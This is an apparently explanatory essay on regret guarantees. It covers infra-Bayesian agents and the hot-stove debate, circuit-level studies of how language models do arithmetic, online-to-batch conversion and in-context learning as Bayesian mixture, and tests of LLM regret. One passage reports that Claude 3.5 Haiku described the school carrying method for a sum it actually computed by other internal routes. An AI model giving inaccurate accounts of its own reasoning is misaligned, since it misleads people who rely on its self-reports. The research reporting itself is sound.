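An agent with low regret against this law must average at least about 5/8 on every sequence that obeys it, including the square-free one. If it had some odd habit that made it do worse there, Murphy could produce exactly that sequence, and the agent's regret against the law would be high. (An agent that has to name a bit can toss a coin instead of forecasting 0.5, but only if Murphy can't see the toss first. Otherwise the guarantee is just ¼.)

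The bound doesn't depend on where the correct answers are. About 60.8% of positions are square-free, so always answering 1 falls slightly short of 5/8. But an agent that answers 0 at every ninth position and 1 everywhere else is right 71.9% of the time. It satisfies the bound even though it gets eight out of nine of the bits at every fourth position wrong.

For pure prediction, the specialists algorithm does better and takes far less compute. If a specialist is active on every fourth bit, the algorithm's bound limits the total loss on those bits specifically.

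Kosoy replies that an agent shouldn't always get the fourth bits right, because its guesses may influence later bits. If a wrong guess now makes the next three bits easy, an agent that always gets the fourth bits right will do worse overall. On this view, a guarantee should be about total success, as the 5/8 guarantee is. This is a good reason not to demand correct fourth bits from agents in general, but it doesn't apply when we know that guesses have no effect on later bits, as in weather prediction. In those cases the specialists bound is stronger.

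The guarantee also depends on how detailed the laws are. In Matolcsi's main example, the agent loses 10 units for every 1 in the sequence and still loses 1 unit when it chooses action Y instead of X. The foolish policy again chooses Y for as long as the bits match the square-free sequence. On that sequence it loses 7.08 units per round, 6.08 from the bits and 1 from choosing Y.

If the only law is that every fourth bit is 0, Murphy does more damage by setting all the remaining bits to 1, for a loss of 7.5 per round, than by triggering the foolish behavior. The foolish policy therefore has no regret. If the law also fixes every ninth bit at 0, setting the remaining bits to 1 causes a loss of only 6.67 per round. Triggering the foolish behavior now does more damage, so the policy has a regret of 0.41 per round and a low-regret agent can't follow it. Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesian theory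 offers better guarantees than the classical theory, but probably needs a very broad class of very detailed laws.

### The hot stove

The same slack leads to Matolcsi's best-known objection. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove always adds 1 unit of loss, and its law allows everything else in a day to add up to 10. Not touching the stove guarantees a loss of at most 10. If the rest of the day actually adds only 3, the agent could touch the stove every day, lose 4 each time, and have no regret against the law. Having no regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the stove when the rest of the day goes better than the worst case for reasons its law doesn't capture.

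Additional laws could limit the average loss of everything else to 3, or to any other number, but Matolcsi doubts that this works, because the average needs a time frame. A law that requires at least 35 good rounds in every 100 fails in a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad rounds. An average over the agent's whole life would have to refer to its discount rate, and such laws can be unlearnable. Under one such law, the stove burns the agent for half its expected life and turns things to gold afterward. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

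Kosoy first answered that the agent touches the stove to explore, since any learner has to test hypotheses under which an apparently bad action sometimes helps. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring. It had already burned its hand many times, and luck in some unrelated matter then restored its freedom to burn it again.

Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. A typical one picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, so it touches the stove only if the best policy for some plausible hypothesis includes doing so. This expectation is reasonable, but it depends on the algorithm, not the bound, as with the foolish bandit policy in the even-bits problem.

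She then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise disturbs the true law. She soon withdrew it, because several laws can be true at once and may have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out that doing so helps. Nobody in the exchange produced a condition that forbids pointless burns and still permits useful exploration.

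### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which handles only problems without lasting states. The agent stores a finite set of weighted probability models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across the set. After each observation, it updates every model and records the value at stake in the possibilities that the observation ruled out, to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan. With a single model, the agent should behave like a Bayesian one, and the two agents' results were identical on four test bandits.

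In the bandit with ranges of 0.3–0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4–0.8 for arm 2, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. Its regret relative to the better arm is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5. But this comparison is weak evidence for the infra-Bayesian method, because the classical agents had priors that put all their weight on one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2. The test also involves no learning, and the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 however often arm 1 gave the higher reward.

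They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 only if the predictor expects the agent to take just the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below this threshold. However, the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this too tested decision-making rather than learning.

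The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which arm is which. In a "safe" world nothing else happens. In a "risky" world the agent occasionally loses 1,000 units when it pulls the 0.7 arm. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this loss per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary prior probabilities for which arm was which, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had priors for both. Some always chose the action with the highest expected reward, and others used *Thompson sampling*, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

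| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 125 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 610 | 960 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595 | 950 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
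| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6 units, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. An agent that always pulled the worse arm there would lose at most 40 units, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm nearly every time.

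These agents don't use RUE or the decision-estimation coefficient, so the experiments don't test Appel and Kosoy's theorem. Aryal and colleagues say their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds. Their agent protects itself against the worst member of a set the designers chose, and its caution in safe worlds shows how much its behavior depends on that choice. To achieve low infra-Bayesian regret, the agent would also have to include more favorable laws, such as one under which the better arm is harmless, and act on them when they hold.

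## Arithmetic in language models: many heuristics, fixed after training

People designed the rule that weights the experts in every system so far, but not in language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers must then work out what the trained network does. Arithmetic is a good test case because a general method exists, so a model could learn that method, memorize answers, or do something in between.

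### Neurons that recognize patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It used short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", that covered the four basic operations and had answers the model can write as a single token (the unit of text it reads and writes).

Researchers identified the components that matter for arithmetic by running a model on one problem, replacing one component's output with its output from a different problem, and measuring how much the answer probabilities changed. In Llama3-8B, a few *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. *MLP layers* in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

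An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the layer's output. On problems the model got right, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of its performance.

Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. One is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its vector favors those answers. Another responds to results divisible by 8. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass on information that later layers use.

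The team used a program to match neurons to rules. Suppose k of the possible problems fit the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". The program took the k problems on which the neuron contributed most to the correct answer, and counted a match if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For rules about a single operand, it chose the problems by the neuron's activation alone. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

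That figure may slightly overstate the support for the theory, because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at neurons and tried many ranges and remainders for each type. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* also acknowledges that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so studies like this one will tend to find them.

### How the rules produce an answer

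The model gives every possible answer a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Active neurons raise or lower these scores. Suppose one rule favors results from 150 to 180, a second favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Below 1,000, each rule fits dozens or hundreds of answers, but only 158 fits all three. If each rule adds the same amount to the scores of the answers it favors, 158 has the highest score.

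The model sums the evidence from its neurons, as PAQ does in logistic mixing. Like a specialist, each neuron is inactive on most problems, but it has no loss of its own for SBayes to use.

When Nikankin's team switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. It didn't fall further because several rules apply to each problem, and the others still make the right answer more likely. Switching off neurons from several applicable rules at once reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero at every training stage the team tested.

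On average, the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score. The mistakes therefore came from relevant rules having too little influence, not from a shortage of rules. A good selection rule should correct this kind of failure.

### Approximate sums, last digits and circles

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in the company's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. To add 36 and 59, the model does two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a memorized entry for 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying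 the 1.

The last-digit rule covers only a narrow piece of arithmetic, but the model uses it in many contexts. For example, it helps the model predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models use a more compact method. It found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent each number as a position on a line and on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models add two numbers by adding their angles. On the ten-step circle, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5.

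They tested this by replacing GPT-J's internal representation of a number with a reconstruction from the line and circles alone. For addition, the reconstruction worked nearly as well as the original. Replacing the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted periodic functions kept roughly 75% of the performance. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they accept that this method of adding may be one of several in an ensemble.

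The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 can be described as a heuristic or as a reading from the ten-step circle. The accounts differ mainly on whether the heuristics share a structure. Unrelated heuristics could leave gaps anywhere, whereas neurons that read from the same circle would handle every last digit in much the same way.

Later work partly supports a common structure. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* traces the addition to layer 18, where separate groups of neurons calculate the sum modulo 2,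 5 and 10. The researchers could change the month in the answer by changing the model's position on the circles that represent these remainders. However, they had to amplify the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the search for heuristic neurons on arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a core set of neurons shared across all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

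These neurons write the answer, so copying their activations also copies the answer, which makes the result a little less impressive. It still suggests that the failures begin earlier, when the neurons receive the wrong input. Like Feucht's team, Naganna and colleagues studied Llama models from 2024, so we can't infer from either study how the strongest models of 2026 add.

### Orbits: one law or many

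Researchers studying arithmetic look inside a model for its rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a model learns a new task from a little data. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law, since the force follows from the masses and the distance.

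The force predictions were poor. The team summarized them with a program that searches for formulas, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one law, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The five formulas are weak evidence for five separate rules inside the network, because a formula search applied to bad predictions can return almost anything. A broader test on 100 small artificial tasks is more convincing. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Models trained on the board game Othello had a related weakness. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often got the board wrong but still got the set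 of legal moves right.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to Vafa's team dividing each coordinate into 7,000 unrelated tokens, which made it hard for the model to learn which positions are close together. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A transformer given 100 past positions then learned the parameters of each planet's Keplerian ellipse, while one given only the last two learned the Newtonian forces.

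The ellipse model also made better long-range predictions, so a regret bound for predicting positions would give no reason to prefer the force model, even if we would trust the force model more on a new problem. Low loss on one task doesn't determine which of several good predictors a network has learned, or whether that predictor will be useful elsewhere.

### From low regret in training to low error in use

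A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, so the online bounds do not cover its later use. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to some sum, and a user asks for that sum 10,000 times. The model is wrong 10,000 times. If Hedge had 1,000 rules and one of them gave the right answer, its expected regret would be at most 186. (A model can adapt to examples within a prompt, but that happens without any change to its weights.)

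A weaker guarantee can survive the end of training, through an argument called *online-to-batch conversion*. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from one source, and the learner sees each example once:

1. Let h(t) be the learner's predictor just before example t. It depends only on earlier examples, so example t is new to it.
2. The expected loss of h(t) on example t is therefore the same as its expected loss on any other new example from the source.
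3. Averaged over T rounds, the expected error of h(1), …, h(T) on new examples equals the learner's expected total loss divided by T.
4. That total exceeds the expected loss of the best fixed predictor by at most the regret bound.

So if we pick one of the T predictors at random and freeze it,

**expected error on a new example ≤ error of the best predictor in the class + (regret bound)/T.**

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, Hedge's bound of 186 adds only 0.019 to the error. If the loss is convex, we can average the T predictors instead of picking one.

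This guarantee covers only the average error over one source. If 1% of the training sums need an unusual sequence of carries, a model can fail on all of them and still have an error of 1%. If half the sums in some later use are of this kind, that model's error rises to at least 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the source has changed. A change of format can also affect accuracy. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B got the same 2,520 multiplications right 96.9% of the time in Python code but only 65.3% of the time in word problems.

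Ordinary training also departs from the argument's assumptions. Developers usually keep the last set of weights, but the theorem covers one chosen at random from training or an average. They may also go through the data many times, as Vafa's team did with 25 passes, and the examples are no longer new after the first pass. The largest gap comes earlier in the argument, because the conversion needs a training method that already has a regret bound.

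### When gradient descent has a regret bound

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. After each example, the algorithm calculates the gradient g of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights w a small step η the other way. In 2003, Martin Zinkevich proved that this method has a regret bound when the losses are convex.

The proof has the same shape as the one for specialists, but it tracks squared distance instead of relative entropy. Let u be any fixed setting of the weights. One step changes the squared distance to u as follows:

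|w(t+1) − u|² = |w(t) − u|² − 2η g(t)·(w(t) − u) + η²|g(t)|².

If the loss is convex, the learner's loss exceeds the loss of u by at most g(t)·(w(t) − u). So whenever the learner does much worse than u, its weights move closer to u. Summing over T rounds gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTG²/2,

where D is the distance from the starting weights to u, and G is the length of the largest gradient. The best step size, η = D/(G√T), gives

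**regret ≤ DG√T.**

If D is 10 and G is 1, the regret over a million examples is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per example.

This result applies to part of the arithmetic case. Suppose we froze what every neuron responds to, let the neurons add directly to the answer scores, and trained only the amounts they add. The log loss would be convex in those amounts, so gradient descent would have low regret against the best fixed combination of these heuristics. Mattern's bound for logistic mixing also relies on this convexity.

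Real training also changes the heuristics, which makes the loss non-convex. For example, one neuron in a network might detect results from 150 to 180 and another might detect results that end in 8. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, gives different weights but the same predictions. If the loss were convex, the weights halfway between these two settings would do at least as well. But at that point both neurons are the same blend of the two detectors, and the network will usually do worse.

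Theorists have proved similar regret bounds for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The output of such a network is almost linear in its weights, so the loss is almost convex. But its hidden neurons also barely change, whereas Nikankin's team observed heuristic neurons forming gradually over Pythia's training.

Probably no efficient method has low regret against the best network on every dataset. A DNF formula is equivalent to a small two-layer network, with one neuron for each "and" and an output that checks whether any of them is active. By online-to-batch conversion, an efficient low-regret learner for all such networks would also learn DNF formulas efficiently. Real text is presumably much easier than the worst case, which would explain why gradient descent works so well, but nobody has a regret bound for the way large language models are trained.

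### Bounds that depend on which model is true

Another approach is to ignore gradient descent and study what an ideal learner could achieve with the same network. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) study a Bayesian mixture over every possible setting of a network's weights, with a nearly uniform prior. They want to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still predict new data well.

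A bound that holds equally for every source the network can represent would be useless here, because there are too many of them. The bound of Feder and colleagues is *non-uniform*, meaning that it depends on which source is the true one. Let W be the total prior weight of all settings whose predictions are within ε² bits per symbol of the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over n symbols,

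**expected regret per symbol ≤ ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/W).**

The proof drops every setting outside this neighborhood from the mixture, just as the proof of the simpler single-expert bound drops all experts but one. The resulting bound holds for any ε, so we can choose the ε that makes it smallest.

Suppose n is 10 million and ε² is 0.001. If the settings close to the true source have a total weight of 2^(−100,000), regret is at most 0.011 bits per symbol. For another source that the same network can represent, the nearby settings might have a total weight of only 2^(−10 billion), which gives a useless bound of about 1,000 bits per symbol.

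Simple sources tend to have large weight because when a pattern needs only a few neurons, the network's other parameters can take many values without much effect on the output. In a linear model, by contrast, nearly every parameter affects the predictions, so all sources are about equally hard to learn.

The main theorem assumes log loss and a realizable problem, meaning that some setting of the weights matches the true source. Realizability is a strong assumption for a model of human text, although Feder and colleagues outline how to relax it. The bound also applies to the whole mixture, whereas training normally produces a single network. They suggest approximating the mixture by training several networks with the right kind of random noise added to gradient descent, then averaging their predictions. For a large network, though, the noisy process could take impractically long to sample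 the mixture correctly.

The experts in this mixture are complete networks, not the heuristics inside one. The bound could help explain why training finds a good set of arithmetic rules, but it doesn't show that the network gives those rules good weights on any particular sum. Nobody knows W for the sources that matter to a language model, so we can't calculate the bound for such a model.

### Accuracy and the worst case

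High accuracy can hide systematic failures. Llama3.1-8B solved 98% of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, which leaves about 200 errors. A heuristic that usually works can fail when the numbers are larger or there are more of them to add.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes such a case. A model that writes a sum from left to right must predict each carry before it has added the later digits. The models studied look only one digit ahead to do this. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry into the hundreds depends on the units digits, which the heuristic doesn't use. With two numbers, only a digit sum of 9 causes this problem, but with three, the later digits can carry a 2, so sums ending in 8 cause it too. The heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more.

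Even if a more capable model made no mistakes on any of these tests, we couldn't infer a worst-case guarantee from its score. Testing all 10,000 two-digit sums shows whether the model gets those sums right in that format, but nobody can test every longer sum in every wording.

A frozen network can have a worst-case guarantee if someone verifies how it works. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add n-digit numbers and checked both its algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, including rare edge cases. This guarantee comes from inspecting the finished network, so unlike online-to-batch conversion, it doesn't require future sums to come from the same source as the training data.

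## Transformers that choose among predictors as they read

A frozen language model can still change its predictions as it reads, because each prediction depends on the text before it. If a prompt contains several examples of an unfamiliar task, the model often does better on the last one than on the first. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It could serve the same function as Hedge's weights by shifting influence toward whichever predictor has done well so far.

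### Why training favors a Bayesian mixture

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how ordinary training can produce this behavior. Suppose training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a task θ at random, with probability P(θ).
2. Generate a sequence x from that task.
3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce its log loss on x.

Nothing tells the network which task produced the sequence, so it sees each x with probability

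P(x) = sum over θ of P(θ) × P(x given θ).

This is the Bayesian mixture over the tasks. If the network gives x probability Q(x), its expected loss is the average of −ln Q(x), while the mixture's is the average of −ln P(x). Subtracting gives

**network's expected loss − mixture's expected loss = sum over x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).**

The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the mixture is the best possible predictor for this kind of training. A network's excess loss measures how far its predictions are from the mixture's.

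Suppose the task is to predict flips of one of two equally likely coins. The first gives a 1 with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. The mixture initially gives a 1 probability 0.5. Each 1 it sees multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. After a single 1 the odds are 4 to 1, so the predicted probability of another 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two 1s it is 0.76. A network with frozen weights can make these predictions by comparing the number of 1s and 0s in its input. If it ignores its input and always predicts 0.5, its expected loss on the bit after a single 1 is 0.096 bits higher than the mixture's.

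*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that a trained network can match the mixture only if some setting of its weights reproduces the mixture's predictions and training finds that setting. The derivation does not show that either condition holds.

### A small average gap is not a regret bound

On every sequence, the exact mixture of the two coins loses at most one bit more than the better coin. This bound isn't guaranteed for a trained network, because the network's excess loss is an average over sequences, weighted by P(x).

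Each coin produces the 256-bit string that alternates between 1 and 0 with probability 0.16¹²⁸, or about 2⁻³³⁸. If a network's loss on this string were 1,000 bits higher than the mixture's, its expected training loss would rise by only 1,000 × 2⁻³³⁸ bits. Training would almost certainly never correct the fault, and tests on random sequences from the training mix would never find it.

Showing that a network has low regret on every sequence requires a proof, because experiments can only show that it is close to the mixture on average or that it had low regret on the sequences tested.

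### How close transformers get

Researchers can measure the gap only on tasks for which they can calculate the exact mixture. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one two-layer transformer on the pair of coins above and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. They tested both on sequences from the pair. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

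The narrower training reduces loss very little here and can increase it a lot elsewhere. On any string of 128 zeros and 128 ones, the exact mixture of two coins has a loss of 338 bits, compared with 260 for the exact mixture over all biases.

Feder and Urbanke also used a source with hidden structure. Each of its 16 symbols stands for the values of two variables that change independently, and the assignment of symbols to pairs of values is different in every sequence. A predictor that infers the pairs can learn from fewer examples. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true probabilities. For a predictor that ignored the pairs, this excess was 0.124. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, at 0.134 and 0.143, so they had apparently not found the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040.

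In a variable-order Markov source, the number of past symbols that affect the next one depends on what those symbols are. The optimal predictor for such sources is a form of context tree weighting. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained several kinds of network on these sources, using 64 million sequences of 256 bits. On 6,000 new sequences of the same length, their largest transformers had the same average regret as context tree weighting, although they had no context trees programmed into them.

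### Using a heuristic only when it helps

These networks can also turn a narrow rule on or off to suit the sequence. One such rule is to find the last time the current symbol appeared and predict whatever followed it. This copying rule helps when each symbol influences the next, but hurts predictions when the symbols are independent.

Feder and Urbanke measured the value of copying by training two matched transformers, one on ordinary sequences and the other on shuffled ones, from which it could learn how common each symbol was but not how to copy. They then tested both on ordinary sequences. When the symbols were independent, the transformer that could copy did slightly worse. When each symbol strongly influenced the next, its loss on the prediction after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits lower than the other transformer's, almost exactly the 0.262 bits that a Bayesian predictor gained from the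 order of the symbols.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found similar behavior in a transformer trained on two kinds of Markov chain, one in which the next symbol depends only on the last symbol and one in which it depends on the last three. The transformer learned to identify the kind of chain from the input and then use the matching statistics. Three-symbol statistics can describe both kinds, but one-symbol statistics need much less data.

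### Memorized tasks and general rules

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied a case where part of the selection seems to happen during training. In one of their three experiments, each sequence consists of colored balls drawn from an urn, and training uses a fixed collection of D urns. There are two natural predictors:

- The *memorizing predictor* is the Bayesian mixture over the D training urns.
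- The *generalizing predictor* allows for any mix of colors, so it counts the balls seen so far and adds a small constant to each count.

The transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when there were few urns and like the generalizing one when there were many. For intermediate numbers, they started close to the generalizing predictor and moved toward memorizing as training continued. The same thing happened in linear regression and a classification task. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) likewise found in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* that a transformer estimates probabilities from its input, instead of memorizing, only if the network and its training set are large enough.

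Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change as a competition between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizing predictor fits the training urns better, but it is more complex because it has to store them all. After N training steps, they set

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × (its advantage in average loss) − (its extra complexity),

where the complexity term grows with D. They then average the two predictors with the weights that these odds imply. With three fitted constants per setting, this formula reproduced the transformers' predictions very well. In the urn task, the rank correlation averaged 0.97.

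In this formula, training fixes the weight between the two predictors, and the input can only shift weight among the memorized urns. This would make a regret bound much worse. Suppose the generalizing predictor has a fixed weight of 10%. The average gives each outcome at least a tenth of the generalizing predictor's probability, so it can lose up to 3.3 bits more than that predictor *on every ball*. A Bayesian mixture that started with the same weight would lose at most 3.3 bits more in total.

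However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training urns, so we don't know whether the weight would shift on sequences from a new urn. Training doesn't reward such a shift, since every training sequence comes from an urn the network could memorize. Feder and Urbanke's training did reward it, because they trained their networks on three families of sources at once, and the networks had to infer the family from the input. After four symbols, the four-layer models were within about 0.005 bits of the Bayesian predictor.

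### Outside the training mix

A transformer that copies the mixture perfectly can still predict badly on a new kind of task. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols that stood for pairs under a fixed mapping, then scrambled the symbols in the test. None of the hypotheses in the training mix fits a scrambled source. They calculated that the Bayesian predictor's excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum possible, would level off at 2.237 bits per symbol as the sequence grew. After 1,024 symbols, the excess loss was 2.309 bits per symbol for the transformer and 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor. Both have low regret against the sources in the mix, but all of those sources are poor models of the scrambled one.

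In another test, the source changed after 256 symbols, which had never happened in training. Even 768 symbols after the change, the transformer's loss was 0.350 bits per symbol higher than it would have been without the change, close to the 0.345 predicted for a Bayesian who assumes that sources never change. Fixed Share is designed for such changes, but training had never rewarded anything like it.

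When Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the input length from 256 to 1,024 bits, their transformers no longer predicted as well as context tree weighting, although some older recurrent networks did much better. The bound for context tree weighting, by contrast, holds for inputs of any length.

The same team tried to make the mix as broad as possible by training networks on the output of random computer programs, hoping to approximate Solomonoff induction. The resulting transformers were slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, so some of their learning carried over. The team says it can't guarantee that the networks are as universal as Solomonoff induction.

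### Do language models have low regret?

Nobody can write down the training mix of a commercial language model, so nobody can calculate the model's gap from the Bayesian predictor. But researchers can measure the model's regret on sequences they choose. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for GPT-4 and several weaker models.

In most of the prediction tests, the model chose between two actions. Each round, the prompt listed the losses of both actions in all earlier rounds, and the model output a probability for each action. The prompt included no instruction to minimize regret. Some of the losses were random, and others followed a straight line or a wave. The models also played six standard two-player games and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

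No finite experiment can show that average regret will shrink toward zero, so the team used two statistical tests:

- The trend test counts how often the average regret falls from one round to the next, and checks whether this is more often than chance would explain.
- The regression test fits total regret to a power of the number of rounds. An exponent below 1 suggests that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

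GPT-4 passed in most cases and sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms with proven bounds. In a longer test of 500 rounds, the prompt gave only each action's total loss. On uniformly random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a tuned version of Hedge. At those rates, ten times as many rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 7 and Hedge's by about 4.

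Both tests are fairly easy to pass. A learner whose total regret after t rounds is 1 + 0.3t would pass them, because its average regret falls every round and its fitted exponent is below 1, but its average regret never drops below 0.3. In the games, the team measured ordinary regret rather than policy regret, so a player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma would also pass.

### Where GPT-4 failed

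Park and colleagues also tried sequences designed to be difficult. In the first, the better action alternates every round, a classic way to make follow-the-leader fail. GPT-4 detected the alternation and had low regret. On another patterned sequence, it did better than the standard algorithms when given the full history, but much worse when given only the totals. Since Hedge needs only the totals, GPT-4's success on that sequence probably came from detecting the pattern rather than weighing the actions by their records.

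Two other sequences defeated it:

- **Noisy alternation.** One action loses between 9 and 10 units and the other loses less and less over time. The two swap roles every round.
- **An adaptive opponent.** After the model states its probabilities, the opponent gives a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other.

In both cases, neither test could reject the hypothesis that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner that always split its probability evenly would have had almost no regret on the noisy sequence. Against the adaptive opponent, a more confident learner loses more. One that puts 90% on its favorite action loses 9 units per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so the learner's regret is at least 4 per round. Hedge avoids this by staying close to an even split when neither action has a clear lead.

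The team suggests why ordinary training might produce low regret. Suppose the training text contains noisy records of how good some options are, followed by the choice that was actually best. Under further assumptions about the noise, a model that predicts such text perfectly behaves like *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, an algorithm with a proven regret bound that adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result. A version of this algorithm fitted to GPT-4's behavior predicted GPT-4's regret well on the ordinary sequences but not on the ones where GPT-4 failed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data fit the assumptions.

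### Newer measurements

Later studies have looked more at bandits. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma2 27B, a fairly small open model, reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the action that looked best among those it had already tried. Such an agent can have linear regret, because it may never try the best action. Training two smaller Gemma2 models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning lowered their regret.

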